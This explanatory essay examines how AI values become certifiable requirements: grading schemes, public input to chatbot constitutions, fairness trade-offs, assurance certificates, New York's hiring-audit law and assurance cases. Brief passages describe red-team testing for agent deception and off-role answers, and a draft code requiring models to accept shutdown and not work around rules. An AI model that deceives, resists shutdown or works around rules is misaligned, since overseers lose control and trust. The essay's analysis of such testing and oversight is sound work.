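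The comparison with energy labels is a little flattering, because a fridge is graded on the electricity it uses, while most of the VDE indicators concern what a company has done or documented. A company can get a middling grade for its consent process by checking it for manipulative design and telling users what it found, without fixing anything. None of the privacy indicators measures whether users understood what they agreed to.

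The indicators for human control have a similar weakness. A system designed to hand over smoothly to a human operator gets a D even if nobody has ever tested the handover. To get an A for protecting the operator's own judgement, a company must, among other things, record both what the system proposed and what the person decided. A lender could meet that requirement even if its reviewer had approved all of the software's last 10,000 proposals. Anyone who read the records would see the problem, but the grade doesn't depend on what they contain.

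Averaging can also hide a serious failure. The scheme converts grades into scores from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and a value's grade is the rounded average of its criteria's scores. Privacy has three criteria, one of which is whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that gets a G for breaking the GDPR and an A on the other two criteria averages 2, which is a C, and few buyers would guess that a C for privacy could mean the company is breaking privacy law.

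This would be easy to fix, because the scheme already lets some indicators act as a veto within a criterion, and legal compliance could act as a veto on the whole value. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also set no minimum grade, leaving companies, users and governments to decide which grade is good enough.

### Who decides what society values?

Under IEEE 7000, project teams, stakeholder groups and the organisation's leaders decide which values a product should respect (ISO/IEC/IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2022). The standard states that following its process cannot guarantee an ethical system, and that the process is less usable for generic products whose eventual use is unclear. The second limitation is a problem for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for many different tasks.

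The way a team looks for values affects what it finds. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students in Vienna who studied an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and it identified privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which hadn't seen the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness was the most important value. The customers cared less about privacy if sharing their location got them help quickly.

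IEEE 7000 has the company's leaders and stakeholder representatives rank the values, and they must consider outside commitments such as laws and human rights agreements when they do. These commitments could move privacy back up the shop's list, so Spiekermann and Winkler don't conclude that the shop may ignore it. The ranking matters a great deal because there are more values than any company will write tested requirements for. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up, for example, found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote.

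Law is the obvious first source of societal values, because elected legislatures make it and courts enforce it. But laws are slow to change, differ between countries and often use words such as "appropriate" that someone else has to define. Opinion surveys are quicker and reach more people, but respondents rarely have to consider the drawbacks of their answers. For example, they can say that a human should review every loan decision without learning that this would make loans more expensive.

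Deliberative panels give people time to think about such drawbacks. The 99 randomly selected citizens in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion law before recommending a change that voters approved in a 2018 referendum. Panels are expensive, though, and the organisers influence the result by choosing the questions and expert witnesses.

Expert bodies broadly agree on principles. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness, and notes that guidelines from the EU, the OECD and the UK emphasise similar values. It also says that people still have to link such principles to measurable factors case by case. Expert bodies probably agree partly because nobody has yet had to attach numbers to the principles.

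Lists of principles can also miss what matters about a particular product. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example from 2017, a user tells a voice assistant, "I am so sad." Amazon's Alexa in the US answered that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian company Yandex's assistant answered, "No one said life is a fun event." The first answer favours compassion and the second toughness, but the usual lists include neither value. If millions of children grow up with one of these assistants, the choice could affect them beyond their conversations with it.

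Companies' own documents tend to be the most detailed source, because a company has to decide how its product will handle each kind of request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, as an evolving document and a public reference point that outsiders can criticise. This is an advantage over unwritten rules, but the company decides which criticisms to accept, and upholding some values would cost it money.

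### Two attempts to ask the public

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write principles for a chatbot's "constitution", a written list that developers use in training. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

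The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

Software then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the estimated probability that a random member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the score was 0.45, so statements that only one group liked scored low. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing constitution had that many, and they thought training was more likely to work with a similar one. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85%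 agreement in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method was meant to prevent that, but it protects a minority only if the software identifies the minority as a group. Suppose there are two groups, and 5% of each rejects a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the statement easily gets in. Wheelchair users or members of a small religion could be in this position.

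The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution, which is the evidence a certifier would need.

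OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Each participant read five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each, rather than writing rules. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

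The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. The model that ranked the answers was trained on human preference data, so it may have ranked some as people would, regardless of what the Model Spec says. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes without checking with the participants that the proposals matched what they meant. Its internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and adds that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

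The public provided the input in both exercises, but the companies' researchers and reviewers chose the cut-offs and made the final decisions. A regulator could use the same methods to write binding requirements for companies.

Microsoft wrote its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

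These rules are easier to check than most of what a public vote produces. A tester could order a model to stop partway through each of 3,000 tasks. If it stopped every time, the rule of three would put its true failure rate at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But in the draft, human control mainly means control by the people who run the system. For someone whose loan application the software has rejected, it may mean a review by a person with the power to change the decision, and a system could pass the shutdown test without offering one.

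### Two groups and one test

Definitions conflict most sharply for fairness. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B have a medical condition. In both groups, a test finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of people without the condition. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
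| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Positive results that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Negative results that are right | 80% | 94% |

The test seems fair to sick people, who have the same chance of a correct result in either group, and to healthy people for the same reason. It seems less fair to people who test positive. In group A, four out of five of them have the condition, but in group B only half do. If everyone who tests positive has an unpleasant operation, half the operations in group B are unnecessary.

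The company could try to fix this by requiring stronger evidence before the test flags anyone in group B. Suppose the stricter cut-off flags 2.5% of healthy people but only 40% of sick people. The test now flags 80 sick people and 20 healthy ones in group B, so a positive result is right 80% of the time, just as in group A. But it misses 60% of the sick people in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

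A better test for group B would help, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. If it found 80% of cases and 80% of its positive results were correct, it would wrongly flag 40 of the 800 healthy people in group B, or 5%. Healthy people in group A would then be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

Let *p* be the share of a group that has the condition, *t* the share of those people the test flags, and *f* the share of everyone else it flags. The number of correct flags for each wrong one is *pt* / ((1 − *p*)*f*), which is 4 in group A and 1 in group B. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the ratios must differ, unless *t* or *f* is zero.

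Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar one for risk scores in 2016. They considered three requirements: a given score means the same thing in both groups, people with the condition get the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. They showed that a score can meet all three requirements only if the condition is equally common in both groups or the score predicts perfectly.

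Both papers discuss COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, the software had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims could be true because they used different measures of fairness and the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

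Somebody therefore has to choose, and the right choice depends on what happens to the people a product flags. If a positive result leads to a free scan, the worst outcome is probably a missed case, so equal detection rates matter most. If it leads to jail or a refused loan, wrongly flagging people is a bigger concern. The law may also rule out some solutions. US law, for example, bars employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes in hiring tests.

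VDE SPEC 90012 lets the company choose its definition of fairness. A company earns credit on Hauschke and Hildebrandt's fairness indicators for having a definition and ways to measure it, whatever the measurements show. Only the top grade requires the company to develop the definition with the affected groups. A lender could look for the definition that makes its software look best, publish a justification for it and still get a B, the second-best grade, on that indicator.

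Even a tester without the prejudices that worried the British focus groups would have to pick a measure of fairness. People can see which measure the tester picked if the certificate reads "finds true cases equally often in both groups, to within two percentage points" rather than just "fair".

### When every product passes

A value can also be undermined when every product meets its requirement. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants. If they use different products that make mistakes independently, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being rejected everywhere. If they all use the same product and it gives the same CV the same result each time, the chance is one in five. Each product's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing each product separately doesn't reveal the difference.

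Privacy can erode in the same way. One app might share its users' postcodes, another their dates of birth and a third their sex, and an assessor might reasonably consider each disclosure harmless. Together, these three facts uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of Americans, depending on the estimate.

People also change their behaviour when a product improves. The audience at van de Poel's lecture gave the example of efficient light bulbs, which saved less energy than expected because people installed more lamps. Similarly, an accurate symptom chatbot might lead a health service to employ fewer nurses, so that patients who can't use the chatbot wait longer. The Delft institute's report notes that people can only judge whether a value has been realised by looking at the whole system, while the method breaks requirements down to individual components.

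IEEE 7000 partly addresses this, because companies that follow it consider which values a system would affect if people used it at scale. But a company can do this only for its own product, since it doesn't know which other employers will buy the same hiring software or what information other apps share. RAi UK also warns that heavy reliance on generative AI threatens cultural nuance, and no single chatbot's test results would show that. A regulator would have to look across the market, for instance by measuring how many qualified applicants get rejected everywhere they apply.

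Averages can hide failures within a single product. It may be good enough if 90% of patients understand a privacy notice, but people expect other requirements, such as respecting the right to reach a nurse, to be met every time. A standard should set a target of no failures for these requirements and give people a way to complain and get help when the product fails them.

### Does a certificate freeze one side's view?

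A more basic objection is that values conflict and change, so any certificate favours those whose values prevailed when the standard was written. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues criticise design methods for treating values as static, noting that sustainability was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technology. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* says that truth and the prevention of harm emerged as values for social media platforms after the rise of fake news and political polarisation.

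The meaning of a value can also change. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, made people nearby feel their privacy was invaded even when it wasn't recording. Van de Poel uses this example to show that designers who had thought of privacy as a matter of information also had to consider privacy in physical space. An accurate certificate of how the device handled data would not have addressed the complaint.

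Design can sometimes avoid a conflict between values. Engineers originally planned to protect the Dutch coast at the Oosterschelde with a closed dam, which would have destroyed the saltwater ecosystem behind it. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, objections from fishermen, environmental groups and others led to a barrier that closes only in severe weather. A similar conflict arises in AI when a company tests its hiring software for racial bias. The company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but it should also collect as little data as possible. A separate body could hold the ethnicity data and give the company only the overall results. But design cannot remove a conflict that follows from mathematics, as in the case of the two groups.

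One reply to the objection is that people can accept a decision they disagree with if they had a fair chance to influence it. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than discover the true moral theory. People may also agree on a requirement for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a libertarian and a trade unionist could both want a person to review rejected job applications. Van de Poel warns, however, that negotiation can favour the powerful and neglect marginalised groups and future generations, so inviting everyone to comment isn't enough to make a process fair.

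Publishing the trade-offs is a more practical reply. Ganapati and Desouza argue that the data and algorithms underlying AI systems should be contestable and open to public debate. If the medical test's certificate listed the detection rate, the rate of wrong flags and the reliability of a positive result for each group, critics could argue that the company had chosen the wrong measure. The certificate would still favour one side, but the other side would have the figures it needs to get the standard changed. Premise 3 is much more plausible for such a certificate than for one certifying only that a product respects privacy or treats people fairly.

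Standards also have to change when the critics are right, which can take years. The EU decided in 1999 to ban bare battery cages, but the ban only took effect in 2012. The furnished cages it still allows must provide 750 square centimetres per hen. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, which is too slow for AI products that change every few months. It would be better to review an AI standard every year or two, or sooner if the law changes or many people complain about something the standard doesn't measure.

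## What existing assurance schemes certify

Even when a value has been turned into a checkable requirement, a buyer still needs a certificate that covers it. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for auditing work, announced in May that it had earned AIUC-1 certification, in addition to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 covers how the company's AI agents behave when testers try to make them fail, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages AI, and SOC 2 covers how it protects customers' data. An accountant considering the software will also want to know how often it misses an error in a set of accounts, and could easily assume that one of the three covers this.

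Premise 4 of the argument for assurance is that the certificate covers the relevant product and claim. Buyers can check this more easily than the other premises because a certificate has a stated scope. But scopes vary widely, and the international guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI is unfinished. The draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), was open for public comment until 3 November.

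### Auditing the company

An auditor who assesses a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examines its management system, including its AI policy, risk assessments, defined responsibilities, and routine for finding and correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company chooses which apply to its work and justifies leaving out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

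In a webinar comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) noted that the Act requires procedures for designing and verifying each AI system, whereas the standard sets requirements for a company's processes and includes controls the company can select. BSI has since published a separate standard, BS EN 18286, for companies that have to comply with the Act.

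Suppose the symptom chatbot's maker has a rule that its medical director must approve every release after seeing the test results. The auditor would check that the director signed off the last few releases. This is useful because, without such a rule, a company could release a dangerous update without any doctor noticing. It also helps a clinic predict how the company is likely to handle the next problem, which no single test can do. But the auditor doesn't judge whether the director was right to approve a particular release.

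SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' body. An accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. In a Type 2 report, such as Fieldguide's, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over several months. This matters to a clinic because the chatbot's maker holds patients' medical details, but a company can protect those details well and still have a chatbot that gives bad advice.

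### Assessing the product

The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a scheme in which an IEEE-authorised assessor judges a particular AI system against four ethical criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Accuracy is not among them, so a clinic could learn that a chatbot's maker explains its design choices clearly and handles data well without learning whether the chatbot's advice is sound. IEEE also offers a CertifAIEd qualification for individual professionals, so a company that advertises the name might have a certified product or only a certified employee.

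BSI sells several assessments, and a buyer who sees only BSI's name can't tell which one a company has passed. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) describes three that BSI launched in October 2026. One covers biometric systems under the EU's AI Act. Another, the *AI Risk Management Assessment*, is for a specific product that doesn't legally need an assessment. BSI uses guidance from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to examine how well the company identifies, controls and manages the product's risks.

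This is closer to what a clinic wants than an audit of the whole company, but it still concerns how the company manages the product. Neither set of guidance sets a maximum miss rate for a symptom chatbot. The company could record missed emergencies as its most serious risk, decide that 5% is tolerable, monitor the figure every week and still do well in the assessment.

The October scheme most relevant to our clinic is BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. BSI tests a language model that a company has adapted for its own purposes against "defined, measurable criteria", checking whether its output is accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. BSI's description doesn't list the criteria, so a clinic would need to ask the chatbot's maker for them and for the results. If the tests included realistic emergencies and the report gave the miss rate, the clinic would have most of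 what it needs.

Some assessments test a product against the company's own claims. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes another service as verifying a client's claims about performance, bias and robustness. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that BSI confirmed the performance claims of Corsight, a facial recognition company, after testing its software on controlled datasets, checking it for bias and measuring how it performed on poor data. This stops companies from exaggerating, which is very useful when buyers can't easily tell good products from bad. However, an assessor could verify a chatbot company's claim that its product catches 90% of emergencies, even though the product would fall far short of the 98% standard.

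### Attacking an agent every three months

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also insures agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the checks consist of quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Fieldguide mentions thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists behaviour that outside testers look for, including deception, bias, offensive content, high-risk advice and answers outside the agent's intended role.

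On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The pairing makes sense because an agent with access to customers' records can cause harm through weak security or its own behaviour. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents.

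Business risk differs somewhat from risk to patients. A chatbot that sends nearly everyone with a headache to hospital exposes the clinic to few lawsuits but wastes its patients' time. Red-teaming also measures how an agent copes with people who are trying to break it, whereas most patients use it in good faith but describe their symptoms badly. A chatbot could withstand 3,000 adversarial tests and still miss a heart attack because the patient called it indigestion.

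The date on the certificate matters too. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. This is sensible given how fast AI changes, but two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements.

### A toolkit without a pass mark

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and free software toolkit, in 2022 so that companies could test their own AI systems. It covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. The company answers questions about its processes and runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, and the toolkit produces a report. AI Verify sets no ethical standards or pass marks, and its makers don't guarantee that a tested system is safe or unbiased. A buyer such as a clinic receives scores without a benchmark standard to compare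 them to, and usually has to trust that the company ran the tests properly.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, including hospitals and banks, with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that general benchmark tests rarely matched the risks of a particular application, and that they had to work out with its users what could go wrong. Realistic test data was hard to obtain, so testers often had to create it. Many used language models to grade answers, which works only if people check a sample of the grades. Our chatbot's laboratory faced the same difficulties, and solving them separately for every application is expensive.

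The table compares the schemes from the point of view of a clinic that wants to buy the chatbot. It includes the two European routes, which apply to products that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Who assesses it | How often | What the clinic still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | A certification firm | Yearly | Whether the chatbot works |
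| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product, on four ethical criteria | An authorised assessor | When commissioned | Whether the advice is accurate |
| BSI product risk | How the company manages one product's risks | BSI | When commissioned | How much risk the company accepted |
| BSI language-model performance | A model's output | BSI | When commissioned | Which criteria BSI used, and the scores |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | An agent under attack, and the company's controls | An audit firm and testers | Tests quarterly, controls yearly | Whether ordinary patients get good advice |
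| AI Verify | A product and the processes behind it | Usually the company | When it chooses | Which scores are good enough |
| EU self-assessment | A product, against the AI Act | The company | Before sale and after major changes | Whether an outsider would agree |
| EU notified body | The product's documentation and the company's quality system | An outside body | Before sale, then periodic audits | How well the chatbot does at this clinic |

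For this clinic, premise 4 is mostly false as a description of current certificates. Only BSI's performance test might cover the claim that matters most, depending on its criteria. A clinic could combine certificates, for example an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company and a performance test for the chatbot, but each additional certificate raises the price of the product, and the combination can still leave gaps.

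### Two routes to a CE mark

When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, companies will have to assess these systems before selling them in the EU. In the first of the Act's two assessment routes, called internal control, the company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to check the product before it is sold, although the authorities can investigate later.

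Manufacturers approve their own software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, and their own systems for grading students in schools. The CE mark in a product's documents records the manufacturer's approval, but someone whose loan application a bank's software rejects may think an inspector approved the software.

The other route requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority appoints to assess products. The body examines the company's quality system and the product's technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the company's evidence is inadequate. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. During that time the body audits the quality system periodically, and a major change to the product requires a new assessment.

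Among those listed uses, only biometric systems might need outside assessment by a notified body. Their makers can choose to assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but must use a notified body if no such standards exist. In March 2026, BSI obtained temporary accreditation in the Netherlands to assess biometric systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people into categories (BSI, 2026). If BSI certifies a system that reads shoppers' moods, it confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements, but shoppers might still object to it.

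AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure with the AI requirements added. Our symptom chatbot would probably count as a medical device and so need assessment by a notified body. Hiring software would not need this assessment, even though rejected applicants are no better able to judge the software than patients are to judge the chatbot.

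The case for self-assessment is mainly practical, because there are few qualified assessors and a small company could wait a long time for one. Self-assessment also forces a company to write down its evidence, which an official or a court can demand later. That probably deters some companies from selling bad products, but it works only if somebody checks, and New York City's experience with hiring software is discouraging.

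### New York looks for biased hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but not for age or disability.

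Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the law. The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks good candidates, since software that selected people at random would score close to 1.

Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and all of them select 50 of the men. Nine select 48 of the women, but the tenth selects only 30. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.92 in the pooled data, and a woman who applies to the tenth employer can't see that its own ratio is 0.6.

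Most applicants won't find any ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The city's narrow definition of a tool probably explains part of this. A tool that produces a score is covered only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. If recruiters see a score next to each CV but may also consider other things, the employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters rarely interview anyone with a low score.

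An employer with no report on its website might therefore use no such software, have decided that its software is exempt, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to publish a statement either way. Applicants to the other 373 employers would then have learned that the employer used no tool, or they would have had a specific omission to complain about.

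The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, which is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools were misdirected.

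The law was still better than having no audits. It got some employers to publish figures they would otherwise have kept private, and gave researchers data to count. But it was supposed to inform applicants, and even a flawless audit of a covered tool gave them no information about the tools that employers had decided were not covered.

### Building an argument for the chatbot

Most of these schemes give the buyer a conclusion. In an assurance case, the company also sets out its argument for the conclusion, so that others can check that argument for mistakes. Engineers have long used assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms.

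The company starts with the claim that our chatbot is safe, then divides this into smaller claims about missed emergencies, false alarms, access to a nurse and updates. One of these might be that when adults at this clinic use version 3 in English, it misses at most 2% of emergencies. The evidence for this is the laboratory's test, in which the chatbot missed 1.5%.

Next, the company has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. It has to argue first that if the chatbot does well on 400 written cases, it will do about as well on other written cases of the same kind, and then that it will do about as well with real patients.

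Both steps are unreliable. Because of sampling error, the true miss rate on such cases could be as high as 2.9%, so the company must either weaken its claim to "at most 3%" or run a larger test. The error in the step to real patients could be larger. Suppose one in 20 patients with an emergency leaves out the crucial symptom, and the chatbot misses half of these emergencies. Even if it misses only 1.5% of the others, its overall miss rate is about 3.9%.

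Safety engineers call a doubt that would defeat the claim a "defeater". The company should list every serious one along with what would resolve it:

| Doubt | What would resolve it |
|---|---|
| The company had already seen some of the cases | A test with new cases |
| Patients leave out symptoms that the written cases include | A trial in which people describe symptoms in their own words |
| The doctors who wrote the answers got some wrong | A second panel that doesn't see the first panel's answers |
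| The clinic has more older patients than the test did | Separate results for each age group |
| An update has changed the chatbot | A new test, or proof that the change couldn't affect the advice |

The clinic's manager may not be able to resolve these doubts but can ask which remain. If the company has no answer to the second doubt, the clinic might use the chatbot only with a nurse on hand to ask follow-up questions. Later evidence can also overturn the claim. If hospital records show that the chatbot misses 4% of emergencies, the company has to withdraw the claim, however well the chatbot did in the laboratory.

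Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York extended this method from safety to ethics in 2023. Their pattern for an ethical assurance argument is meant to show that using a system for a given purpose in a given setting is ethically acceptable. It requires separate arguments that the system brings benefits, that its remaining risks are tolerable, and that it doesn't unduly restrict people's control over their own lives. A further argument, about justice, addresses whether the benefits, risks and restrictions are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Transparency supports all of these arguments, because nobody can judge them without seeing the evidence.

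The argument about justice can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in an overall safety claim. In the earlier example, the chatbot met the 98% standard overall but missed 1% of emergencies among younger patients and 5% among older ones. Under York's pattern, the company would have to explain why older patients should bear five times the risk, especially if the main benefit is that the clinic spends less on nurses. The company might respond by sending all older patients with chest pain straight to a nurse.

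An assurance case can also become a way of defending a conclusion that nobody really questions. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The companies and officials responsible had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work was full of errors and had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. A list of doubts is therefore most useful if someone with no stake in the product helps to write it.

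### Eleven interviews and four possible verdicts

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that outside assessors could use to evaluate many kinds of AI. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor then interviews everyone from executives to users and grades the system on a "maturity matrix" with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The prototype also includes a template for the final report.

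The matrix has separate grades for process and outcome. In one row, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people did the job before AI, and the outcome grade depends on whether the system fits the way they work. A conscientious team can earn a good process grade and still build a system that fits poorly, which a certificate for the company's procedures would not reveal.

The report gives the whole system one of four verdicts: it meets best practice, it meets only baseline expectations, it fails to meet them, or the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. The last verdict is particularly useful because without it a company could avoid a bad result by withholding evidence. If New York had required something similar, employers that refused to show how they used their hiring tools would have had to publish that fact.

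Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a system to help allocate housing assistance. They found problems that a test of the software could have missed. One designer of the tagging tool said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people who needed homes but had no way to find out.

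Six experts in assurance and related work then gave their views on the prototype. Most thought that it was comprehensive and that professionals could learn to use it, but one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another found it too high-level, and a third thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

This is encouraging evidence that structured interviews can uncover problems, but it doesn't show that the prototype improves AI systems. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they barely tested the half of the method that concerns outcomes. They didn't interview anyone in need of housing, and the firm had already abandoned the tagging tool. The accounting firm PwC, which sells AI assurance (PwC, 2025), sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the work. The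 US government also contributed funding.

### Should a certificate cover what happens to people?

The Digital Trust Council wants certification to go further. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have learned to document responsible processes without showing that the results benefit anyone. They see AI as a market for lemons, in which companies gain little from being careful. They also argue that testers examine models rather than the settings where people use them, and that companies stop once they have met the minimum because assessments concentrate on avoiding harm.

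A review of ten schemes, laws and tools found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. On a scale of none, partial and strong, the researchers rated ISO/IEC 42001 "none" for impact, and the AI Act's high-risk rules and IEEE CertifAIEd "partial". They based the ratings on their own reading of public documents. They conclude that a product could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, pass the EU's assessment and follow NIST's framework while doing no measurable good.

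Their alternative is independent certification with several tiers. A company could reach the lowest tier mostly with evidence that responsible companies already have, and would need progressively better evidence of real benefits to reach higher tiers. They base it on LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, in which a building can earn points for water, energy and materials without excelling at everything. They hope large buyers will demand certificates, just as SOC 2 spread because corporate customers asked for it rather than because a law required it.

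The basic idea is right for our clinic, which buys the chatbot so that sick patients get help sooner. The company's documents matter only if they make this more likely. Evidence about outcomes would also cover problems nobody thought to test. For example, if frightened patients stopped using the chatbot halfway through, the laboratory's 2,000 written cases wouldn't show it.

Proving that the chatbot caused an outcome is much harder. If serious harm falls by a fifth in the year after a clinic adopts it, the cause might be the chatbot, a milder winter or an extra nurse. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning patients to the chatbot or the usual service. If one patient in 1,000 normally suffers serious harm, a trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fifth. That is a year's patients from about 135 clinics the size of ours,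 and the company would probably update the chatbot many times before the trial ended.

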